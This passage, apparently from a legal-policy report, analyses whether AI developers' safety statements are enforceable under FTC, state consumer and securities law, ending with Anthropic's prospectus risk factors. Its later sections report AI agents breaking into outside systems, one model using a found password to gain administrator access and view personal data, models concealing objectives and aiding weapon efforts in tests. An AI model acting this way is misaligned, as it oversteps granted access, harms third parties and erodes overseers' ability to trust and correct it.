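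The reversal does little to protect a developer that makes false safety claims, because the Rytr case was about what customers might do with a tool. The commissioners wrote that companies which "deceive consumers about the capabilities of their generative AI" should be held accountable, and cited DoNotPay as an example. But the reversal shows how much enforcement depends on who runs the agency. Rytr had signed a final order, and a year later a different set of commissioners decided there had been no valid case against it.

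### Four sentences put through the test

The FTC has not ruled on any of the following sentences, so the results are estimates.

Companies put lines like "We take safety seriously" on product pages and in replies to journalists, so consumers are often the audience. Such a line would probably still be unenforceable on its own, because it promises nothing measurable and most people would hear it as ordinary corporate talk. It could matter alongside a more specific claim. If a developer wrote that it took safety seriously and had tested a product with child psychologists, but had done no such testing, the vague statement would add to a false net impression.

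Anthropic describes the goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap as "not hard commitments". The roadmap's main readers are probably researchers, officials and people at other AI companies, and few consumers will ever see it. Those who do will find the disclaimer in the text itself, so it would be hard to call a goal a promise. Even with the disclaimer, publishing a goal the company had no intention of pursuing would misrepresent its current plans. An announcement that the company has met a goal is a statement of fact and needs evidence like any other.

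**"These safeguards are active"** is the easiest of the four statements to enforce. It is an express claim of present fact about safety, so the FTC would presume it material and expect the developer to have evidence for it. A page that tells parents how a chatbot protects teenagers is clearly aimed at consumers. A system card is a harder case because most of its readers are specialists. But Evolv's customers were schools and other organisations, so a hospital that relied on a system card when buying access to a model could presumably count as a consumer too.

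It also matters which safeguards the statement is about. Parents care whether protections for their children work. A company that uses a model to write software may care a lot about safeguards that stop the model from deleting the company's files, but little about those that stop strangers from making nerve agents.

Suppose that a developer promised in 2024 to run a certain test before every release, and deleted the promise in 2026 without telling anyone. If it skipped the test while the promise was still on its website, that is a fairly ordinary misrepresentation, provided that the promise was aimed at consumers and mattered to them. If it deleted the promise before skipping the test, its current policy is accurate, so the FTC would have to argue that customers still believed the old promise and that the company should have corrected them. That argument would be plausible if the company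 had advertised the promise widely, but hard to make if the promise appeared only on page 14 of a technical policy and few customers knew about it.

### Whether the voluntary pledges are enforceable

The law firms Davis Wright Tremaine and Kelley Drye both saw that the FTC might act on the 2023 White House pledge. In *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren’t Just Voluntary* (2023), Kelley Drye argued that the FTC could enforce the pledge as it stood. The firm pointed out that some of the companies had repeated the pledge on their own websites, and that the FTC can act on a broken promise even if the company made it in a blog post.

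The argument has good precedents. Kelley Drye pointed to the many companies the FTC charged with falsely claiming to follow the Safe Harbor and Privacy Shield programmes, two voluntary schemes for transferring Europeans' data to the United States. The FTC has also challenged companies that falsely claimed to follow the advertising industry's own rules. Kelley Drye conceded that much of the White House pledge was vague or about the future, but thought some parts were "actionable now", including the promises to test models and to report their capabilities and limits.

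This seems to describe the FTC's powers correctly. The firm also predicted that the FTC "probably will" find ways to enforce the pledge, but more than three years later the agency has announced no such case. Bringing one would be difficult for several reasons.

The pledge may not be commercial speech. The FTC (2016) acknowledged, in a policy on advertisements that look like news, that it can regulate only commercial speech. It decides what qualifies partly by factors from a 1988 case, in which it refused to dismiss a complaint about an R.J. Reynolds advertisement written like an opinion piece on smoking and heart disease. So a company can't avoid regulation just by writing as if it were joining a public debate. But R.J. Reynolds was discussing the health effects of a product it sold. A promise to the president about unreleased models is less like advertising, although repeating it on a page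 for customers would make it more so.

Materiality is probably the biggest difficulty. Unlike a privacy promise, a promise to pause training protects the public rather than the person who reads it, and a customer may even prefer a developer that doesn't pause. But the FTC doesn't ask whether consumers' preferences are sensible, so it would be enough to show, as surveys could, that many customers chose a developer because they thought it was responsible. The FTC may also assume that a company advertises what it believes its customers care about. A developer that uses its safety record to win business would find it awkward to argue that its customers don't care about safety.

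Developers can also protect themselves by stating goals instead of promises and by adding exceptions. Courts and regulators distrust hidden disclaimers, but most of these qualifications are in the main text. Oddly, this means Section 5 poses the most legal risk to developers that make the clearest promises and little risk to those that make none.

Federal courts have held since the 1970s that private citizens cannot sue under Section 5, so enforcement depends on the FTC. The agency files a complaint when it has "reason to believe" that a company is violating the law or about to, and when it thinks a case would be in the public interest. Five commissioners voted on the Evolv settlement, three on Workado's final order, and two on the AI policy statement of July 2026. A few commissioners can therefore decide that a developer's broken promise isn't worth pursuing, even if the case is strong.

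The sums at stake may also be small. For years the FTC used section 13(b) of the FTC Act to recover money from companies that had deceived people. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court unanimously held that this section allows only injunctions, which are orders to do or stop doing something. As Ferguson explained in the Evolv case, the section also covers only violations that are ongoing or about to happen. A developer that has already withdrawn a false claim could therefore argue that the section no longer applies.

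The FTC has a slower route to compensation. It can obtain an order through its own administrative process and then ask a court for redress, if a reasonable person would have known that the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. It can also negotiate, as it did with DoNotPay. In Evolv's case, it got around the limit by treating the company's enforcement of contracts it had won with misleading claims as a continuing violation. Ferguson supported this approach but placed it "on the very edge" of the FTC's authority, and a fellow commissioner, Melissa Holyoak, thought it exceeded that authority. The approach would do little for ChatGPT's monthly subscribers, who can already cancel.

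### State laws and *Kasky v. Nike*

State consumer-protection laws avoid some of these limits. Kelley Drye describes the states' powers over deception as "virtually identical" to the FTC's, but the remedies are often stronger, and many states also let consumers sue. In California, the attorney general can seek up to $2,500 for each violation of the unfair-competition law without first obtaining an order, so the total could be large for a product with millions of users. Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI under this law, among others, in November 2026.

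California's Supreme Court considered a company's public statements about its own good conduct in *Kasky v. Nike* (2002). In the 1990s Nike faced accusations that workers in its suppliers' Asian factories were underpaid and mistreated. It replied in press releases and in letters to newspapers, university presidents and athletic directors. Marc Kasky, a California activist, sued, alleging that these replies contained false statements. Nike argued that it was taking part in a public debate, where the First Amendment protects speech most strongly.

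The court ruled for Kasky, four to three. It considered the speaker, the audience and the content of the speech. Nike sold shoes, its audience included people who bought them, and it was making factual claims about its own operations. The court held that Nike's statements were commercial speech, even though they were also part of a public controversy, so California could apply its false-advertising laws to them. The dissenters objected that Nike's critics could speak freely while Nike risked liability for every mistake in its replies.

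Much of what AI developers publish about safety would fit the majority's description. When a developer writes a public blog post about how it tested its latest model, the speaker is commercial, the audience is partly commercial because it includes the developer's users, and the post states facts about the developer's own product. An executive's view that Congress should regulate AI would not fit. The ruling is therefore a good answer to the objection that safety policies aren't advertisements, at least in California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based.

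Kasky v. Nike has two weaknesses as a precedent. The US Supreme Court took the case and then dismissed it in 2003 without deciding the constitutional question. Nike settled later that year by agreeing to pay $1.5 million to a labour-monitoring group, so no court decided whether its statements were false.

The second weakness is that Kasky probably couldn't bring the case today. He sued on behalf of the public and did not claim that Nike had harmed him. In 2004 California's voters limited private suits under these laws to people who have lost money or property because of the unlawful conduct. A paying subscriber might argue that they bought a chatbot only because of a false claim about its safety. Someone who uses the free version would have much more trouble, and an advocacy group like the Midas Project would normally have to persuade a public prosecutor to sue. Families who sue developers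 over deaths rely mainly on other areas of law.

### The proposed policy statement of July 2026

On 1 July 2026 the FTC proposed applying the deception test to AI models' answers. It targeted developers that distort those answers "to achieve undisclosed ideological objectives" (FTC, 2026). President Trump had ordered the agency to address state laws that require changes to truthful outputs. The FTC named Colorado's AI law as an example and argued that federal law overrides such laws where they conflict.

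As lawyers have described it, the proposal does not mention safety frameworks, but its theory of implied claims is broad. It assumes that developers have told consumers, explicitly or implicitly, that their systems aim to give the best answer possible. Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Seeks Comment on AI Accuracy Policy Statement* (2026) notes that the FTC supports this premise with quotations from the companies' marketing. If general marketing can imply a promise of accuracy, it could presumably also imply a promise of reasonable safety. The 1983 letter already treats offering a product for sale as an implied claim that it is fit for its purpose.

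The FTC would let a developer avoid liability by disclosing that its system puts other objectives first. A line in the terms of service would not be enough, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor (2026). The disclosure would have to be prominent and persistent enough to change what consumers expect, especially if it contradicts the company's other marketing. By the same reasoning, a frank warning in a system card would not correct a misleading claim on the sign-up page.

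This is awkward for safety work, since training a model to refuse dangerous requests also steers its answers. ZwillGen's *Truth Isn’t a Factory Setting* (2026) explains that the FTC exempts cybersecurity measures and measures against speech that the First Amendment doesn't protect. The FTC also doesn't treat ordinary errors, or "hallucinations", as deception, because they result from the limits of the technology. But some refusals may fall outside the exemptions, possibly including refusals to explain chemistry that is legal to publish in a textbook.

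ZwillGen, a law firm, considers the proposal unworkable. It argues that a model has no natural state for developers to distort, because every answer results from design choices, and that most questions have no agreed best answer to compare with. The firm asked three leading models to name the three most influential Americans of the twentieth century, and each gave a different, defensible list. It would prefer the FTC to stay with substantiation, which means asking what a company claims about its system and whether it has the evidence. That approach would suit safety claims better, because developers publish specific statements about their tests that an investigator could compare with the records.

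The FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) was open for comment until 31 July, and the Federal Register still listed it as a proposal at the end of August. Even a final version would only give companies the FTC's interpretation of Section 5. It would not have the force of law, and a court could disagree with it.

### The investigation of Anthropic and OpenAI

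On 30 September 2026 the FTC confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over dangers to consumers. The investigation had begun that summer. *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (Associated Press, 2026) put it in the context of recent incidents in which AI agents had exceeded their instructions and broken into outside websites. The confirmation came a day after technology leaders signed a self-regulatory accord at the White House (Ruberry, 2026, *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*).

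In mid-October the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI for information on what CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) calls "potential consumer protection violations". The subpoenas were civil investigative demands, which an agency can issue before any lawsuit. Each was 50 pages long, according to Curi's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). The FTC requested documents on security incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, as well as marketing materials.

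The request for marketing materials is the best sign that the FTC is considering deception. Its staff could use the documents it requested to compare what a company told customers about its safeguards with what its employees knew. Outsiders can't make that comparison from system cards. But the FTC may also be considering unfairness, which doesn't depend on any statement. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits don't outweigh. A company whose agents broke into other people's systems could be charged with unfairness even if it had published nothing about safety.

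On 26 October the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. A spokesperson told Curi that individuals at other AI companies had received demands too, but did not identify them. Anthropic was presenting its share offering to investors that day, and had warned them that the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to its models' design. Curi thought the focus on Anthropic appeared to confirm another warning, that the company would face disproportionate government scrutiny. This is possible, given its disputes with the administration, but the FTC had also subpoenaed OpenAI and planned to send demands to more companies.

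None of this is a finding that either company broke the law. After a demand for documents, FTC staff would still have to recommend a case and the commissioners would have to vote for a complaint, which the company could then settle or fight in court. By early December 2026 the FTC had announced neither a complaint nor a settlement. If it brings a case, a settlement is the likelier outcome, since most of its privacy cases ended that way. A settlement could bind the company for 20 years, but it would leave open whether a voluntary safety policy counts as a representation to consumers.

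## What securities law says about safety statements

Investors also read developers' safety statements, and US law gives them rights that chatbot customers lack. They have a stake in safety because an accident could ruin the company. How securities law treats these statements became a pressing question in November 2026, when Anthropic went public and raised $81.3 billion, the most ever in an initial public offering, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

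Two statutes mainly determine how securities law treats safety statements. The Securities Act of 1933 governs the sale of new shares, and the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 governs trading and contains the general ban on fraud. Both protect people from losing money on a false statement, so they help with AI safety only where a safety failure costs investors money.

### Rule 10b-5

The SEC's main anti-fraud rule, Rule 10b-5, forbids anyone to make "any untrue statement of a material fact" in connection with buying or selling a security. It also forbids leaving out facts that are needed to stop a statement from misleading. A private investor who sues has to prove six things:

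1. The defendant made a false or misleading statement of fact.
2. The fact was material.
3. The defendant acted with scienter, meaning an intent to deceive or, in most courts, extreme recklessness.
4. The statement had a connection with the purchase or sale of a security.
5. The investor relied on it.
6. The investor lost money, and the falsehood caused the loss.

The Supreme Court said in *Basic v. Levinson* (1988) that a fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably think it significantly changed the total mix of information. For an event that may or may not happen, courts weigh its probability against its magnitude. A small chance of catastrophe may not be material under this test, because shareholders can't lose more than their shares are worth, even if the catastrophe would end civilisation as well as the company. For a company worth $1.5 trillion, a one-in-a-thousand chance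 of ruin is an expected loss of $1.5 billion, or 0.1% of its value. The State of AI, a newsletter, makes the related point that this legal framework is built on the assumption that the worst outcome is financial.

Many cases fail because investors can't establish scienter. Since 1995 their complaint has had to set out facts that make an inference of fraud at least as convincing as any innocent explanation. A developer's safety researchers may know that a safeguard is weak while the person who wrote the blog post does not, and courts are often reluctant to combine one employee's knowledge with another's statement to find scienter. An email showing that an executive had seen the bad test results would help, but investors usually can't demand such documents until their complaint has survived a motion to dismiss.

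The connection with a sale is easier to show. In *SEC v. Texas Gulf Sulphur* (1968), a case about a press release that played down an ore discovery, a federal appeals court held that the rule covers statements made in a way that would reasonably influence investors. A blog post, an interview or a system card can qualify, even if it doesn't mention shares. In 2018 Elon Musk tweeted that he had "funding secured" to take Tesla private. The SEC sued, and he and Tesla each paid $20 million.

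The rule also covers companies that have never listed, such as the blood-testing company Theranos. In 2018 the SEC charged it with raising more than $700 million by fraud, citing false claims in media articles as well as in presentations to investors. This matters for AI because developers have raised so much of their money privately. By the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's count in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), Anthropic had raised $141 billion before it listed.

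Reliance is much harder to prove for private shares. Courts usually presume reliance for anyone who buys on a stock exchange, because they assume the market price reflects public statements. A private investor has to show that they personally relied on the blog post, and a large fund that could have asked for the test results will struggle to explain why it trusted the post instead. The fund's contract may also say that it relied on nothing outside the contract.

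The SEC doesn't need to prove reliance or loss to enforce Rule 10b-5. Under a related provision, section 17(a) of the Securities Act, it can also win some cases about the sale of shares by proving only negligence. But people who never bought or sold shares can't sue under Rule 10b-5, even if a false safety claim has badly hurt them.

### Opinions and half-truths

Developers often present their safety conclusions as beliefs. The Supreme Court addressed such statements in *Omnicare* (2015). Omnicare, which supplied medicines to nursing homes, had told investors that it believed its contracts with drug makers were lawful, and the government later sued it over alleged kickbacks. The Court held that a sincere opinion isn't false merely because it turns out to be wrong. But it can still mislead if the speaker leaves out facts about how they formed the opinion, and those facts conflict with what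 a reasonable investor would assume. The Court's example was a company that says it believes its conduct is lawful without having consulted a lawyer.

Much the same reasoning would apply to the statement "We believe this model is safe to release." An investor would assume that the company had run serious tests and that its own safety team broadly agreed. If the company had skipped the tests, or if the team had advised against release, the statement could mislead even if the chief executive sincerely believed it. One researcher's dissent would not be enough to make it misleading, since the Court wrote that a company need not disclose a single junior lawyer's doubts when six senior colleagues had approved the practice. *Omnicare* concerned a prospectus, but several appeals courts, including the one that covers California, have applied it to Rule 10b-5.

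A company is usually not liable under Rule 10b-5 for saying nothing. In *Macquarie v. Moab Partners* (2024), investors complained that an infrastructure company had not mentioned a coming shipping rule that would hurt its business of storing heavy fuel oil. The Supreme Court held unanimously that a pure omission does not violate the part of the rule that deals with false statements, even where another regulation required the disclosure, but that a half-truth does. The Court gave the example of a child who ate a whole cake. Not telling his parents is a pure omission, while telling them only that he had dessert is a half-truth.

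This gives developers an incentive to disclose less. Google published the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro three weeks late, and during those weeks it said little that could be a half-truth. A developer that promptly publishes a card listing the tests its model passed, but leaves out the ones it failed, takes a bigger legal risk than one that publishes no card. Statutes that require disclosure can correct this incentive, but Rule 10b-5 mostly doesn't.

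### Puffery, promises and forecasts

Courts have been reluctant to treat companies' statements about their ethics as securities fraud. Hewlett-Packard's chief executive, Mark Hurd, resigned in 2010 after an investigation found that he had broken the company's code of conduct, which he had publicly championed. Shareholders sued, but the federal appeals court in San Francisco ruled against them in 2017. It called such a code "inherently aspirational" and reasoned that treating it as a factual claim could turn all corporate wrongdoing into securities fraud. In 2019 the federal appeals court in New York rejected a suit over statements by the health insurer Cigna that it was committed to compliance.

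A developer would cite these cases if investors sued over its safety framework. The analogy is reasonable for general principles, such as a promise to develop AI responsibly. It is weaker for a statement that specific safeguards are in place, because an investor can check that against the facts. The Hewlett-Packard decision rested partly on the fact that public companies are expected to publish a code of ethics, so having one is little evidence of how a particular company behaves. SB 53 now requires large developers to publish a framework, which may help them make the same argument about their frameworks.

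A specific promise can be fraudulent, but only if the company did not intend to keep it when making it. A later change of mind does not make the promise fraudulent. In *Wharf v. United International Holdings* (2001), the Supreme Court held that a company committed fraud by selling an option it secretly never meant to honour. Courts disagree about whether a company must update a statement that was true when made, and those that recognise this duty treat it as narrow.

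Anthropic's former promise to pause training shows how little securities law helps enforce safety commitments. An investor who bought shares in 2025 because of that promise would have to prove that Anthropic did not mean it at the time, and there is no public evidence of that. The investor would also have to show a loss, but dropping the promise probably made the shares more valuable, since a company that can keep training in a close race has better prospects than one that must stop. Shareholders therefore have little reason to sue over a broken safety promise unless it leads to an accident.

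The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 expressly protects forecasts. Its safe harbor blocks private suits over a forward-looking statement if the company labels it as one and adds meaningful, specific warnings, or if the investor can't prove that the speaker knew it was false. But the safe harbor applies only to companies that already file regular reports with the SEC, and it excludes initial public offerings. It would not have covered Altman's prediction that OpenAI could "safely relax the restrictions" on ChatGPT, because OpenAI was private when he made it. Courts have developed a similar doctrine for forecasts that come with adequate warnings, which an unlisted developer could also invoke.

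### The prospectus

A company that sells shares to the public must file a registration statement, whose main part is the prospectus. For a first offering, the company files this statement on Form S-1. Liability for what it says there is far stricter than for what it says in a blog post.

Under section 11 of the Securities Act, anyone who bought shares in the offering can sue if the registration statement contained a material falsehood or left out a material fact that the law required. The company is liable even for an innocent mistake, and buyers generally don't need to have read the document. The company's main defence is that something else caused some or all of the loss. The directors, the officers who sign the statement and the underwriters (the banks that sell the shares) are also liable unless they can show that they investigated reasonably and had good grounds for believing the statement.

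That last defence creates a check that few safety disclosures otherwise get. A bank that wants to prove it investigated has reason to ask for the test results behind a safety claim, and its lawyers will want a record of the answer. But the lawyers' aim is to protect the bank, so they may prefer deleting a claim to finding out whether it is true.

Section 12 covers sellers who use a false prospectus or make a false oral statement in connection with a public offering. Buyers can return the shares and get their money back with interest, unless the seller shows that it could not reasonably have known about the falsehood.

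The law also limits what a company can say around an offering. Before it files publicly, it generally can't offer shares except in exploratory talks with large investors. Afterwards it can make written offers only through a prospectus or in a few other regulated forms. An "offer" includes publicity that builds interest in the shares, so a flattering interview can count. If a company breaks these rules, buyers may be able to undo their purchases within a year, and the SEC can delay the sale. In 2004 *Playboy* published an interview with Google's founders shortly before the company's offering. Google responded by attaching the interview to its prospectus, which brought the founders' remarks under the stricter rules for prospectuses.

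Anthropic's announcements show the effect. On 1 June 2026, Anthropic (2026) reported in two short paragraphs that it had confidentially submitted a draft S-1, and cited the rule that permits such a notice. On 26 October, Anthropic (2026) announced the public filing in similarly bare terms and said it would make the offering "only by means of a prospectus". Neither notice mentions safety. Companies can still publish ordinary factual information for their customers if they regularly did so before. A system card for a new model would probably qualify, but a post predicting that the next model will be the safest ever might not, because the exemption for unlisted companies excludes forecasts.

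A listed company must release material news to everyone at once. In July 2012, Reed Hastings, then Netflix's chief executive, posted on his personal Facebook page that viewers had watched over a billion hours in a month. The SEC took no action against him, but in a 2013 report it said that companies may announce material news on social media if they have told investors which accounts to watch. It said an executive's personal page would probably not qualify without that notice. If a researcher at a listed AI developer first discloses a safety incident on their own X account, the post could now raise legal as well as public-relations questions.

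### What safety talk has cost other companies

There are securities precedents about safety for mining, oil and aircraft companies, but none for AI developers. The sums in these cases depended heavily on how specific the companies' statements were.

| Company | Statements about | Result | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Massey Energy | Accident rates and the priority of safety | Judge refused to dismiss; class settled | $265 million |
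| BP, before its oil spill | Progress on safety reforms | Courts refused to certify a class | No class payment |
| BP, after the spill | Rate at which oil was leaking | Settlements with the SEC and investors | $525 million and $175 million |
| Boeing | Safety of the 737 MAX | Settlement with the SEC | $200 million |
| Vale | Stability of its dams | Settlement with the SEC | $55.9 million |

An explosion at Massey Energy's Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners in April 2010. Massey had told investors that safety came first and that its rate of lost-time accidents was better than the industry average. Shareholders alleged that the reported rates were false and that the company put production ahead of safety. A federal judge let the case proceed in 2012, and Massey's new owner settled for $265 million. The claim that safety came first might have counted as puffery by itself,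 but Massey had supported it with figures.

Prosecutors had less success against Massey's chief executive, Don Blankenship. They charged him over a statement, issued to reassure investors after the explosion, that Massey did not condone safety violations and strove to comply with the rules at all times. In 2015 a jury acquitted him of the charges about the statement but convicted him of conspiring to violate mine-safety standards. AI developers use language very close to "we strive to comply" when they write about safety, and the acquittal suggests that it is hard to prove such a sentence was a lie, at least to the criminal standard.

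Investors brought two kinds of claim against BP over the Deepwater Horizon explosion, which killed eleven workers in the Gulf of Mexico in April 2010. Those who had bought shares before the explosion alleged that BP had exaggerated its progress on safety reforms. Some of their claims survived a motion to dismiss, but the courts refused to let them sue as a class. The appeals court reasoned in 2015 that some of them would have bought the shares even knowing the higher risk, so the full fall in price could not measure everyone's loss. Investors who bought after the explosion had a simpler complaint. BP had said the leak was up to 5,000 barrels a day when its internal estimates were higher, and the true figure was about ten times the public one.

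The ruling on the first group hurts anyone who wants to sue over how a developer described its risks. Many people buy AI shares knowing that the technology could go badly wrong. A company could argue that these investors would still have bought at a slightly lower price had they known the risk was a bit higher, so they lost only the difference in price.

Boeing's case is a closer parallel to a system card or blog post, because the SEC relied partly on a press release. After a 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, Boeing assured the public that the aircraft was "as safe as any airplane that has ever flown the skies". According to the SEC, Boeing already knew that a flight-control system posed a safety issue and was redesigning it. A second MAX crashed the following March. In 2022, Boeing paid $200 million and its former chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, paid $1 million, neither admitting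 nor denying the findings. The SEC charged negligence, so it didn't have to prove that Boeing or Muilenburg had meant to deceive.

The SEC's case against Vale, a Brazilian mining company, is the best precedent for voluntary reports. One of Vale's dams collapsed at Brumadinho in January 2019, killing 270 people. In 2022 the SEC alleged that Vale had manipulated safety audits and obtained fraudulent stability certificates. Vale had told investors, in both sustainability reports and filings, that it followed the strictest international practices and that all its dams were certified as stable. Companies write sustainability reports, like safety frameworks, largely for reputation and choose most of the contents, but the SEC still treated Vale's reports as a source of investor fraud. Vale settled in 2023 for $55.9 million, so no court ruled on the SEC's theory.

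In all these cases, the law gave investors money after people had died and a public inquiry or government investigation had found out what the company knew, but it did not make anyone check the dam beforehand.

### False claims about AI

The SEC has punished several companies for false claims about what their AI could do or whether they used any. So far, none of its AI cases has been about a developer's safety claims.

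In March 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid the SEC a combined $400,000 over claims about their use of AI. Delphia had claimed to feed its clients' data into an AI that picked investments, but it had no such system. Global Predictions had called itself the first regulated AI financial adviser, partly on social media. The SEC brought both cases under rules for investment advisers, which don't require it to show that a client lost money.

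Presto Automation, a listed company, sold a voice system that took orders at drive-through restaurants. The SEC found in January 2025 that Presto had passed off another company's technology as its own and had later claimed to have eliminated human order-taking, although people were still helping with the vast majority of orders. Some of the false claims were in its filings. Presto paid no fine. Three months later the SEC and federal prosecutors charged Albert Saniger, the founder of the shopping app Nate, with raising more than $42 million by falsely claiming that AI completed users' purchases. According to prosecutors, the automation rate was effectively zero, and contractors in the Philippines were doing the work. Nate was private, so the case is further evidence that startups are not exempt from securities fraud law.

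The law applied in these cases extends fairly easily to safety statements. "Our AI completes purchases without human help" and "our monitoring covers all internal use of the model" are both factual claims about how a system works. Applying the law to safety is harder in practice because few people outside a developer know what its monitoring covers, whereas Presto's customers could see people typing in orders.

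### Shareholder suits

No shareholder appears to have sued a developer of leading AI models over its safety statements by early December 2026, though suits about AI in general are common. Secretariat's *Trends in AI-Related Securities Class Actions Through 2025* (2026) counted 51 class actions since 2020, of which 33 alleged that a company had exaggerated its use of AI. A second group alleged that companies had been slow to disclose AI's risks or limitations, and a suit over safety statements would fit in this group.

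The closest cases involve driverless cars. General Motors' Cruise unit had to face a narrowed fraud suit in Michigan over statements about its vehicles, according to Law360 (2026). Outlook Business' *Shareholders Sue Tesla, Musk Over Alleged Misleading Robotaxi Promises* reports that Tesla shareholders accuse Musk of misleading them about the regulatory hurdles and technical limits facing his robotaxi plans, citing his social media posts among other statements. During public tests in Austin, the cars reportedly sped, braked suddenly and entered the wrong lane. Entering the wrong lane is a failure of both safety and capability, so these suits don't have to separate the two, whereas suits about chatbots might have to.

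Suits against the large AI companies have been about other things. Microsoft shareholders allege that its leaders praised its AI strategy while the company broke copyright law and fell behind, according to Law360's *Microsoft Heads Accused Of Lying To Investors On AI Strategy*. Law360's *Alphabet Board Accused Of Ignoring 'Blazing Red' AI Flags* describes a derivative suit, in which a shareholder sues the directors on the company's behalf. The suit alleges that Alphabet's directors ignored warnings that Google was misleading the public and unlawfully training its models on people's work and voices.

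Another case against Alphabet shows that even a casual remark can lead to a lawsuit. At Google's developer conference on 19 May 2026, its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said of Gemini 3.5 Pro, "Give us until next month to get it to you." Google did not release the model in June. A complaint filed on 2 October alleges that Pichai failed to disclose disappointing training results, according to Bot Mutiny's *Alphabet Gemini 3.5 Pro Lawsuit Alleges Misleading Timing* (2026). The plaintiff links the fall in the share price to a Bloomberg report of 16 July that the model was months behind schedule. Alphabet can invoke the safe harbor, since Pichai was making a forecast and Alphabet is a listed company. If a court lets the claim proceed, a conference remark that a dangerous-capability test had gone well would be open to a similar claim, with less protection because it is a statement of fact.

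The most likely reason for the lack of safety suits is a shortage of suitable plaintiffs. OpenAI and Anthropic were private, and a safety failure at Google or Microsoft barely affects the share price of a company that size. More developers are now listing. SpaceX, which had bought xAI in February 2026, went public on 12 June and raised $75 billion. Four days later, SOC Investment Group complained to the SEC that the company's filing omitted the exodus of xAI's co-founders, according to Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* (2026). After *Macquarie*, such an omission is hard to challenge under Rule 10b-5. Section 11 is more promising, but only if a rule required SpaceX to disclose the departures or its silence made another passage misleading.

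SpaceX has also tried to prevent such suits, with terms that forbid investor class actions and send disputes to arbitration or to a Texas business court. Law360's *SpaceX May Not Escape Shareholder Suits' Orbit So Easily* calls this a "novel and untested framework", and lawyers expect someone to challenge it. If it survives, small shareholders will seldom find suing worthwhile, and the SEC will be the main enforcer.

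### Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic publicly filed its S-1 on 26 October 2026. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that about 94 of the filing's roughly 300 pages set out risks. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) puts the risk section at 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 for Meta's.

In the best-known passage of its SEC filing, Anthropic says that people inside the company and elsewhere have raised concerns that sufficiently advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" without suitable safeguards. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes several other passages. Anthropic warns that AI systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale". It says its most capable models have shown abilities that could give "meaningful assistance" to people trying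 to develop chemical or biological weapons. It also says that it has deployed safeguards against misuse, but that "such safeguards are incomplete" and some people have already got around them.

The tense of that last admission matters because, as an appeals court ruled in 2021, a company can mislead investors by describing a risk as hypothetical after it has already happened. The case concerned Google, which found a flaw in 2018 that had exposed user data on its social network, Google+, and then filed reports with the SEC that added nothing to its earlier warnings about privacy. Its parent company, Alphabet, later settled for $350 million. Anthropic's lawyers evidently had this problem in mind when they wrote that safeguards "have been and may in the future again be circumvented".

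Anthropic treats its safety incidents the same way. Mills reports that the filing discloses four models that gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. One used a password it had found to gain administrator access, collected more credentials, changed settings and looked at someone's personal information. Anthropic added that it had found no evidence that the models pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks or tried to evade oversight. This is one of the few reassuring statements of fact about safety in the passages that the press has quoted, and investors could sue over it if internal records showed such evidence or showed that Anthropic had hardly looked.

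Anthropic also acknowledges in the filing that its models have become better at concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure whether they behave as intended "may decline as a result", Nolan reports. It warns that because the models do a growing share of its safety research, a misaligned model could undermine that research. It adds that no insurer, and possibly not even the whole insurance industry, may be able to cover a catastrophic accident.

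On the facts, these warnings differ little from what Anthropic says elsewhere. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code merged into the company's production systems, according to Benzinga (2026), whereas the prospectus says "a large and growing share". Anthropic also acknowledged in the risk report that its most concrete tests of research ability had begun to "saturate", or no longer register improvement. Its February report on sabotage was blunter about weapons than the prospectus. According to Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026), the report described two models "knowingly supporting — in small ways — efforts toward chemical weapon development" in some tests.

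The risk reports and the prospectus differ more in their conclusions. In the February report, Anthropic judged the risk from its models' own actions to be low but not negligible. A later risk report raised the misalignment rating after the cybersecurity incidents, but added that the company's arguments "likely still support a designation of 'very low'", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The prospectus passages describe what could happen without rating how likely it is.

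A risk report has to justify continuing to build models, so it has to conclude that the danger is acceptable. The more a risk factor warns investors, the better it protects the company from lawsuits, because investors can rarely sue over a danger the company told them about. The 94 pages are therefore poor evidence of how worried Anthropic is.

Mowshowitz thought that the filing downplayed the danger "quite a lot", since it mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, as a concern that others have raised. This is a fair reading. Amodei has publicly put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%, as Nolan notes, and a risk factor that attributed this belief to the chief executive would have read very differently. An Anthropic researcher had resigned in September with a warning that the leading developers were "gambling with our lives", and a colleague put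 the odds of extinction above 10%, according to Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026). The State of AI pointed out before the filing that if Anthropic underplayed the danger, a serving employee would be on record contradicting its prospectus. The filing partly addresses this by including the words "within our organization", but it doesn't specify how many employees are worried or how much.

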